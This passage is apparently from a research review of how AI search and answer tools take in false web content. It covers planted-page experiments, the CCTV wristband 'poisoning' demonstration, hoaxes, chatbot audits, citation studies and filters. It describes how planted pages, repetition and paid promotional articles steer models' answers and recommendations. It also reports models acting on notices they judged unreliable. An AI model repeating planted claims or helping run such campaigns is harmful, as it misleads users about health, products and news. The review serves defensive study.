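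Two other studies found almost no effect of rank. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reports adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the misleading documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. Chen and colleagues, who tested rank only with Gemini 3 Flash, found no significant effect for three planted pages.

A likely reason is competition from other pages. In FORGE, the nine unaltered pages all offered real brands that answered the question just as well, so the model could start at the top. A research system looking for evidence on a specific point may use the one document that addresses it, wherever it ranks. Shah and Ozgur suspected that their models relied too much on the first result, but they didn't test the false article in a lower position, so their experiment can't show whether they were right.

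The number of false pages has a similarly mixed effect. In FORGE, fooled rates rose almost steadily as Luo and Chen altered more of the ten pages. With Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues had a success rate of 39% with one invented page, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages seemed to come from independent sources. Repeating the same source did not produce this increase. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, though, extra documents added little to the effect of the first.

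Additional pages probably help most when the false claim has to compete with other answers, and they now cost almost nothing to write.

False claims might even spread without further effort from their authors. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents exchange messages and publish articles on a simulated web that they could all search. Some agents promoted invented claims, and up to 96% of the others came to accept them. Acceptance barely declined after the promoters stopped, since their articles were still online and the other agents remembered the claims. Agents that believed a claim also published articles supporting it, but acceptance stayed high even when the researchers prevented this.

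### Answering from snippets

A model can also go wrong because it never opens the page that would correct it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug label. GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenAI's web search, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. In one case, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

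Luna still answered 93.5% of the direct questions correctly, and many snippets contain everything a model needs. But models made more mistakes when they read less. In a test that gave Luna and six open-weight model setups the same saved search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Snippet-only answers also more often cited a page that contradicted them (6.4% against 2.3%).

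This comparison can't show that opening a page prevents the error, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. A smaller test gives better evidence. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the relevant page itself, but none when Walters and colleagues put the page in its input. A weaker model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 when given the page, down from 16.

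They also looked inside three models for signs of how the error arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at each one. When Qwen3-8B failed, the page had still influenced its processing. The footballer's new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers, but the old club overtook it in the last layers and remained the model's answer.

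These errors came from outdated information, so they don't show how often a model would accept a deliberately false snippet. Chen and colleagues ran a closer test by putting the promotional claim in the snippet but not in the page. This worked in only 1.2% of cases on average. A false snippet about a drug's dose might work more often, because it would look like an ordinary fact rather than a promotion for an unfamiliar product.

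### Distrusting a page and using it anyway

A model may act on a page even when it judges the page unreliable. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, some asking for payments or passwords and others announcing changes to schedules or locations. The models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to follow the notice, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower.

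Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the five models, had the lowest figure. It refused every request for a payment or password, but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. The other four were open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B from 2024.

Part of this gap comes from what the user asked for. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and the models also carried out fewer legitimate requests. The models also had no way to check many of the notices. Moving a meeting because the user asked for it is not quite the same mistake as repeating a false dose.

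The study also shows how hard it can be to generate false text for experiments. Kanaan and colleagues used models to write thousands of misleading stories about elections, health and other subjects, and kept those that another model rated credible and worth sharing. They checked 150 of these by hand and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The credibility ratings for these stories therefore don't measure how well the models detect falsehoods. The tests of harmful actions avoid this problem because the researchers made a separate set of deliberately false notices.

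Zhu and colleagues tested research systems only with misleading documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading. Three of these models also powered the open-source research systems, which still adopted many of the false conclusions. So a model may identify a false page when that is its only task, but still rely on the page when it is one of many documents used for a long report.

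### Defenses and their costs

Luo and Chen tested four defenses against fake brands. The table gives averages over the models on which they tried each one.

| Defense | Effect on fake brands | Effect on legitimate recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands and look for support from several sources | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points | Not reported |
| Keep only brands that the model could have named without the pages | Removed 95% | Removed 68% |
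| Keep only brands that appear in at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | Removed 63% |
| Put professionally edited pages first and user-written pages last | Removed 17% | Removed none |

The two filters remove most of the advice that the user wanted. Keeping only familiar brands also defeats much of the purpose of searching, since the model could have recommended those from memory. The four-page rule worked against an attack on three pages, but a seller who placed a fourth could get past it. Reordering the pages doesn't remove advice, but it lowered the fooled rate only from 50.4% to 42.1%.

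The warning raised the fooled rate most in the six closed models, by 24 points on average and by 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think it drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have passed over. The advice to look for several sources may also have backfired, because the fake brand was in three pages and the pages seldom agreed on a real one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the warning helped slightly with skincare, where the real brands varied most from page to page.

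Letting a model reason before it answered also failed to help in this test. The fooled rate was 18 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points higher for GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning switched on. Both are small models, and the result may not hold for larger ones. When a model identified the brand as fake and rejected it, though, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it was fooled.

Warnings worked better in the other experiments. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score in *DRNOISE* from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those with this particular attack in mind. A security-minded prompt lowered the success rate of planted pages by 7 to 11 points for all three models that Chen and colleagues tried it on. In both experiments the model could search again.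 Luo and Chen's models had only the ten pages, so they had no way to look up a doubtful brand.

More caution can also make a model less useful. In Kanaan and colleagues' study, a short warning cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%. Harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when models weren't asked for a credibility rating first.

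Kanaan and colleagues also trained two open-weight models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, and compared them with copies trained only on the genuine examples. On real scams and false claims that none of the models had seen before, the rate of harmful actions was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 97% for its copy, and 16% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 99%. Llama carried out nearly as many legitimate requests as its copy, but Gemma carried out only 84%, compared with 99%. The protection was weaker when the models did not rate the message first, and for Llama it then varied so much between training runs that it may not be reliable.

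## How live answer tools handle false claims

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the pages the model read. Tests of live products cover the whole process, from the user's question to the written answer, but they seldom show which step caused an error. In recent tests, the leading chatbots rejected most of the false stories fact-checkers had already investigated. But ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews have repeated claims that one person had invented the day before.

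### Chatbots, AI summaries and search links

The most direct comparison between AI answers and ordinary search results is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR, a US public broadcaster, ran the test in mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, which rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and one leading question that assumed it had and asked why.

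NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected the first page of links from each. It also collected the AI summaries above the links, except on Yandex, which rarely produced any.

One false story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the pages of links did, and AI summaries did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than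 half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers.

NPR defined failure differently for AI answers and search links. For an AI answer, it asked whether the opening was correct or challenged the false premise, whether any part accurately examined the story or its sources, and whether the conclusion was right. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and any other answer was "muddled". When comparing AI answers with search results, NPR focused on answers that did not challenge the story at all. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one accurate result was enough for the page to pass, and that result could be an article that only gave background on the people or events.

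This rule favors search engines, because a page of ten links fails only if all ten repeat the false story. Suppose each link has an 80% chance of repeating it, independently of the others. The page would then fail 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time, while a summary that repeated one of the ten links at random would fail 80% of the time. The chatbots' lower failure rate is therefore more impressive than it looks. The AI summaries' higher rate may come partly from the rule, but a reader who stops at a wrong summary doesn't benefit from an accurate link further down.

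AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. If the chatbots did better with similar sources, it was probably because of how they used the pages. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Chatbots can also find a correction in a language the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked.

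State-aligned sites may have contributed to some of Claude's failed answers. Those answers cited such sites more often than its successful ones did, but that could also be because some stories had few other sources.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. Thirty questions about state propaganda indeed can't show how often ordinary answers are wrong, and two questions about the same story are hardly independent evidence. But people do search for rumors they have just seen, so the test covers a real use of these tools. Google also said that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

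Such context helps less when it appears late in an answer. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks, which seems right, because many readers would have stopped reading before the warning.

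AI answer tools can repeat a false claim even after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded errors by ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on claims it was investigating, and found some of the same errors after it had published its fact checks. Grok still described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, and two versions of Gemini still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Most of the examples involve images or videos, which are probably harder to match with a written correction than text is, so they are weaker evidence about false text. The examples also don't show how often the tools make such errors.

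### NewsGuard's own audits

NewsGuard also audits chatbots without NPR, and its headline figures seem to conflict. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reported a steep rise in false answers between August 2024 and August 2025. A year later, NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported a lower figure for Western chatbots.

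| Audit | Claims tested | What NewsGuard counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, ten leading tools | False claims in the news | Answers that repeated the claim | 18%, with no answer to another 31% |
| August 2025, ten leading tools | False claims in the news | Answers that repeated the claim | 35%, with an answer every time |
| August 2026, ten Western chatbots | Pro-China false claims | Failures to debunk, including refusals | 24% |

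The 2026 figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because NewsGuard counted refusals separately from false answers in 2024 and 2025 but counted them as failures in 2026. The change mattered most for seven Chinese chatbots in the 2026 audit, which failed 53% of the time, largely because they declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

Under the 2026 rule, the failure rate would have fallen from 49% (18% + 31%) in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, so the same chatbots clearly improved by that rule even though they got much worse by the other. The Decoder notes that debunking also improved over that year. If every answer was a debunk, a repetition or a refusal, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%.

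The error rate can also be calculated without the refusals. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers (18 ÷ 69) repeated the false claim. By 2025 the figure was 35%, which is a real deterioration but much less than a doubling. One likely reason is that the chatbots began using web search to answer many of the harder questions they had previously declined. A refusal would be better than an answer with a one-in-three chance of being wrong when the question is about the maximum dose of a heart drug, but the choice is less clear when it is about a rumor about a politician.

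The audits also used different claims. NewsGuard draws on its own database of false claims, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and the 2026 audit used only those that favor China. Changing the claims can change the rate even if the chatbots stay the same. Because the prompts are about known falsehoods, none of these percentages is the share of everyday answers that are false.

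NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites, which are worth more if AI companies can't tell good sites from bad ones. Its counts are probably still sound, because NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found a similar range of failure rates when he audited some of the same models with similar claims.

NewsGuard's explanation for the rise in false answers warrants more caution than its counts. NewsGuard blames the rise on false content online, some of it planted deliberately by Russian operations and others. The timing suggests that false answers increased when chatbots began to search the web, but it doesn't show that anyone planted pages for them to find.

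### The dispute over the Pravda network

The argument about deliberate seeding centers on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites that the French government agency Viginum first detected. Viginum counted at least 224 sites by April 2024. The sites averaged about 31,000 visits in November 2023, which is very few for such a large operation. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Much of the work appears to be automated, including translation into more than fifty languages.

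Because so few people read this output, the American Sunlight Project concluded that much of it is meant for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it in training. NewsGuard argues that chatbots also retrieve the planted articles through web search and treat them as credible. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, has reported that popular chatbots cite the network.

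These studies measured how much the network publishes and whether chatbots link to it, but not how many answers it changed. A chatbot may link to a Pravda article to say that it is false, as ChatGPT did with the Chinese reports about the petition. The network's purpose is also an inference. Its oldest sites date from 2013, long before ChatGPT, so its founder can't have started it to influence chatbots, though he may have adapted it since.

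Other researchers attribute more of the problem to data voids, topics that few reliable pages cover. According to NPR, a working paper by Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that models may do much better on these questions once their training data includes fact-checking articles. In this view, a Pravda article appears in an answer mainly because no trustworthy source has written about the claim.

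The two explanations are hard to separate because a seeding campaign produces the plentiful questionable sources in Wack's finding. They predict different results for claims that reliable outlets have covered well. If volume sways the tools, thousands of Pravda articles should distort answers even about these claims. If voids are the main cause, a handful of good pages should prevent most of the distortion.

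The existing evidence seems to favor a shortage of reliable pages over the number of false ones as the reason chatbots repeat false claims, but it doesn't rule out an effect of numbers. All six chatbots rejected the monastery story even though Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts had pushed it. But Chen and colleagues fooled Gemini 3 Flash twice as often with three seemingly independent planted pages as with one, when the model also had real Google results to read. A better test would vary the number of planted pages and the number of reliable pages separately for the same claim.

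The network probably gets most of its influence by publishing early. A publisher that puts out 10,000 articles a day in dozens of languages will have something on almost any rumor before a fact-checker does, and in some languages no fact-checker may ever respond. If so, both sides are partly right, and their disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Developers can easily block known domains, but the network added 31 sites in one week in March 2024. People have to write reliable pages, but those pages help against every source of a rumor, including sources nobody has listed.

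### An invented update and an invented championship

A few people have tested data voids directly by publishing a claim that no other page could contradict. The search consultant Lily Ray came across the problem by accident, as she describes in *The AI Slop Loop*. In September 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest news about search. The answer described a new "Perspective" update to Google's ranking, which she knew did not exist, because Google had not named such updates for years. Perplexity cited two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

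Ray's working theory is that a language model invented the update in one article and other sites then copied it automatically. This would explain how one mistake came to have several apparent sources without a propagandist being involved. When she wrote about it in April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools still described the update as real.

In January 2026 she planted a false claim herself. She had AI generate an article about another Google update that never happened, added that Google "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza", and published it on her blog. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her page was the only source. When asked about pizza, they also repeated that detail and connected it to a real episode in 2024 in which Google's AI gave bad advice about pizza. ChatGPT repeated the story as well, but with a warning that the announcement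 did not match Google's official communications.

Ray deleted the article after other sites had begun to copy it. She wondered whether the article had succeeded because her blog has many links and a reputation in the field. BBC reporter Thomas Germain's hot dog hoax is a partial answer, because it worked even though his personal site had little traffic.

Germain's hoax took him about 20 minutes, and Google's data showed practically no searches for its subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. His list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part. ChatGPT and Google's tools repeated the hoax, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's podcast searched for them while interviewing him, Google's AI Overview described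 two of the officers and their achievements.

Germain also reported more serious cases, including answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study from the company that sold it. He told the podcast that about 44% of ChatGPT's answers on the best product cite a list on which a company ranks itself first. That seems to overstate the finding. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* describes what appears to be the same study, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, and says that 44% of the cited pages were "best" lists of any kind.

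### A wristband that did not exist

In its annual consumer rights program on March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed firms that sell generative engine optimization (GEO). Someone from the industry demonstrated the practice with a planted claim that succeeded against real competitors. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries the broadcaster's account of the demonstration, and City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) covers the same story in English.

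The insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site and made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9. He typed in its supposed features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and battery life on the scale of a black hole. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer reviews and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then logged in to blogging accounts he had prepared and published two of the articles.

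Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model praised its health monitoring, repeated the absurd features and recommended it for older people and health enthusiasts, using one of that morning's articles as its source. As with the hot dog championship, no other pages covered the wristband, so this part of the demonstration shows only that the model failed to filter out implausible claims.

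Over three days, the insider published 11 articles: eight supposed expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He then ran a harder test, asking for a smart health wristband recommendation without naming the product. Two AI models placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. Many pages about real wristbands exist, so a lack of information can't fully explain this result.

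CCTV's test was a television demonstration rather than a measurement, and the program did not name the models or say how many others had left the wristband out. But Luo and Chen's experiment with fake brands, which the program inspired, found the same weakness in many models under more controlled conditions.

The program also showed that firms sell this as a service. One manager said his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get them into the top three on any AI platform. He said he has to keep publishing because the AI models change weekly, and their recommendations change too. The head of the company behind Liqing told CCTV that clients dislike "poisoning" by others but want it for themselves, and that his trade can also smear a competitor. Websites that accept such articles charge a few tens of yuan for each. At 50 yuan each, placing 11 articles would cost 550 yuan,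 or roughly $80, which is far more than generating them costs but still cheap for a company with a product to sell.

### What companies and regulators have changed

Google told the BBC that the hot dog query was a data void and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. This is sensible, because a user who sees no summary may at least look at where the claim comes from. It wouldn't help with the wristband recommendation, which answered an ordinary shopping question. The hula-hoop answer still appeared when Scientific American's host looked for it after the BBC published its story.

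Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI answers. It added no new rules, according to PPC Land. The clarification may help against firms that publish fake reviews in bulk, but it will probably do little against a single hoax on a personal website.

After NPR's test, Google updated some of its answers, and Bing stopped producing a summary for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft. These fixes help people who ask those questions, but they don't show that the tools would handle the next false story better.

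China's market regulator promised investigations the day after the CCTV program, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) reports that the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu have also begun work on standards and enforcement. The publicity was probably the best remedy for the Apollo-9, because a search for the name can now find news reports that the wristband is fake.

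Better searching may do more against false claims than new rules would. In spring 2026, Ray watched the paid "Thinking" version of ChatGPT research a real Google update. It went through six rounds of research, added the names of two recognized experts to its searches and limited some searches to pages by those experts. She found its answers better than those of the free version, which most people use. This approach depends on the model identifying reliable experts, which is easier for Google's ranking updates, which a small group of specialists follows closely, than for a new drug or a local rumor.

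### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Readers who want to check an AI answer usually start with its citations. Researchers test these by comparing each claim in the answer with the cited pages. This measures whether the sources support the answer, but a supported answer can still be false if the sources are wrong. For example, Germain's article fully supported the answers that named him champion, and the dose page would fully support a maximum of 200 milligrams.

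The largest such test is from Washington University in St. Louis. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

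| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated Google too favorably.

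The true rate may be lower, mainly because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms. About 60% of the claims that were missing from the cited pages or contradicted by them came from overviews that also cited one of these platforms. If the uncollected pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the researchers downloaded the pages. But the test was lenient in accepting support from any page in the overview's list. A reader who opens only the link beside a sentence would probably find support less often.

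Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support for answers to health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI created to test AI models. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them in September 2026. After correcting for the checking program's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

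The subject alone doesn't explain the gap between the 11% and 43% rates of unsupported claims. In Xu and colleagues' test, health claims had the best support of any category, at 94.8%, although only 74 overviews were about health. The HealthBench questions were much longer than typical searches, averaging 44 words, and often described a particular patient. The researchers who used those questions also judged each statement only by the pages attached to it, not by the overview's whole list. Their checking program was stricter than human checkers, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements while the humans accepted 67%. Even by the human count, a third of the statements lacked support.

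Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and most of the lost points were for missing information. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. This rate covers only questions where the doctors expected a particular mistake, so it isn't the error rate for health questions in general.

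An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, and overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest. Google's model may answer common health questions largely from memory, then add citations that don't reflect where the answer came from. If so, a false page might harm these answers less than expected, but the citations would be of little help to readers checking them. The study can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as that the cited pages were out of date.

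An analysis by the AI company Oumi for The New York Times also found that AI answers can become more accurate while their citations become less likely to fully support them. According to Search Engine Journal, Oumi asked Google 4,326 short factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that their citations did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

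Search Engine Journal and Ray both calculate from the 9% error rate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. If overviews appear in only 13.7% of searches, as Xu and colleagues observed, the result is about 7 million. Both estimates also assume that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions.

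Answers can also be wrong when the source is good. PPC Land reported on a February 2025 BBC study in which four AI platforms answered 100 questions about the news, and 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. A month later, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test in which eight tools tried to identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools still often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and some made up links. Those products are now old, but the test shows that good search results don't guarantee a correct citation.

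Google's overviews often leave out pages at the top of its ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found that they cited only 44.4% of the top five results for the same health questions. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on universities and government health services, and the cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. Xu and colleagues also found that the overviews' sources were, on average, slightly less credible than the first three results, though more credible than the first page of results as a whole.

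## Filters that can be added after the search

A developer who doesn't trust the search results can check them again before the model reads them. The available filters examine very different things, and most would not detect a wrong number.

| Filter | What it examines | What it decides | How the false dose page could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site list | The domain name | Whether someone has approved or blocked the site | The domain is too new to be on a blocklist |
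| Credibility re-ranking | The type of source, or a model's rating of the content | How high the page ranks | No better page matches the query |
| AI-text detector | The wording | Whether a language model probably wrote the text | A person wrote it |
| Watermark | A hidden pattern in the choice of words | Whether a particular company's model wrote the text | The owner used a model without a watermark |
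| Signed record | A digital signature | Who signed the text, and whether it has changed since | The owner signed the false page |
| Claim check | Other pages about the same claim | Whether they support it | The other pages copy the false one |

Detectors, watermarks and signatures give evidence of where a text came from. None of them shows whether it is true.

### Lists of sites

The simplest filter looks up each page's domain in a list. A blocklist removes sites that someone has judged unreliable and passes everything else, while an allowlist passes only approved sites. The false dose page would get past a blocklist because nobody has rated its domain yet. An allowlist would remove it, but would also remove the accurate page on the pharmacist's new website.

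A publisher can evade a blocklist by registering a new domain, which costs about $12 a year. An allowlist is harder to evade, but it still lets false content through when an approved site makes a mistake or lets outsiders publish. For example, a developer who approves a large blogging platform also approves everyone with an account there.

Another option is to keep all the pages and tell the model where each one came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. But when the table from a social media account appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government agency's.

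Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model to ignore repetition and also telling it to consider its sources worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79%. All 13 models are fairly old and had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. Still, a developer with a good list is probably safer removing bad pages than labeling them.

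### Re-ranking by credibility

A milder filter moves doubtful pages down without removing them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × weight

They set the weights by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. If the dose page has a similarity of 0.9 and an unknown source, it scores about 0.32 (0.9 × 0.35). A government leaflet scores higher if its similarity is above 0.35.

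The test used ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately false. With the weights, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two queries it rose. If no false document counted as relevant, the share of harmless but irrelevant documents fell from 20% to zero. Most of the false documents stayed in the top five, perhaps because such a small collection had little else on the same subject.

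The false documents were also accurately labeled, for example as "AI-generated", so they received low weights. When the researchers gave them the labels of more trusted sources, the weights were less effective at filtering them out.

Other systems rate the content itself. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) broke documents into short statements, had a language model rate each one's credibility from 0 to 10, and combined this rating with the statement's relevance. They tested the method on questions that require facts from several documents. The table gives the results for one small model, Llama 3 8B, on 1,000 of these questions.

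| Documents and filter | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No false document | 49.9% |
| One false document, no filter | 19.3% |
| One false document, removing documents that a model rated low | 38.6% |
| One false document, ReliableRAG with a model's ratings | 40.3% |
| One false document, ReliableRAG with perfect ratings | 55.1% |

Removing the low-rated documents recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The more elaborate method did only slightly better with a model's ratings. It did much better with perfect ratings, which no real system has. The quality of the ratings therefore seems to matter more than how the system uses them.

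It can also be hard to tell what a model's ratings are based on. Yu and colleagues' language-model ranker, for example, may have rejected false pages because of their clickbait style rather than their false content.

### Detectors of AI text

The best detectors are now very accurate on English test texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared trained detectors with general-purpose models on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each recognized 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but Visokay and colleagues similarly found that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

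Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many mistakes when AI text is rare. In the earlier example, with 5% of sites AI-written and 1% of human sites wrongly flagged, about one flag in six was a mistake even though the detector missed nothing, because 1,000 sites yield 50 correct flags and 9.5 wrong ones. In general, if a share *p* of the texts is AI-written and the detector flags a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are wrong is

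*f* (1 − *p*) ÷ (*f* (1 − *p*) + *s p*)

The next table applies this formula to measured error rates. It assumes that the open Pangram model finds as much AI text on bilingual pages as on English ones, and that Gemini finds as much in recent news as in the test texts.

| Detector and material | AI text found | Human text flagged | Wrong flags if 5% is AI text | Wrong flags if 25% is AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
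| Open Pangram model, English web pages | 72% | 4.5% | 54% | 16% |
| Open Pangram model, bilingual web pages | 72% | 28.5% | 88% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English test texts | 97% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, recent news articles | 97% | 0.5% | 9% | 2% |

Visokay and colleagues had set the open model to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged a much larger share of them on real pages. Its false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. A detector with this fault could wrongly remove an entire site. The figure for recent news is less certain because it relies on Pangram's labels, and some articles labelled human may have come from newer AI models.

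Detector companies usually advertise a single accuracy figure. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several of these figures, including 99.98% for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% for GPTZero. A developer would learn more from the false-alarm rate on the kind of pages the answer tool retrieves.

Results also depend on how the developer treats text that a person and a model wrote together. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged college application essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but false alarms rose sharply when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI. In languages other than English, the main problem is missed AI text. On a multilingual test set, the open Pangram model detected only 36% of the non-English AI texts, and Pangram 4 detected 71%.

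Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor filter for false content. Suppose again that 5% of human pages and 10% of AI pages are false, and that a quarter of all pages are AI-written. Removing every AI page would lower the share of false pages from 6.25% to 5%, but 90% of the removed pages would be accurate.

### Watermarks

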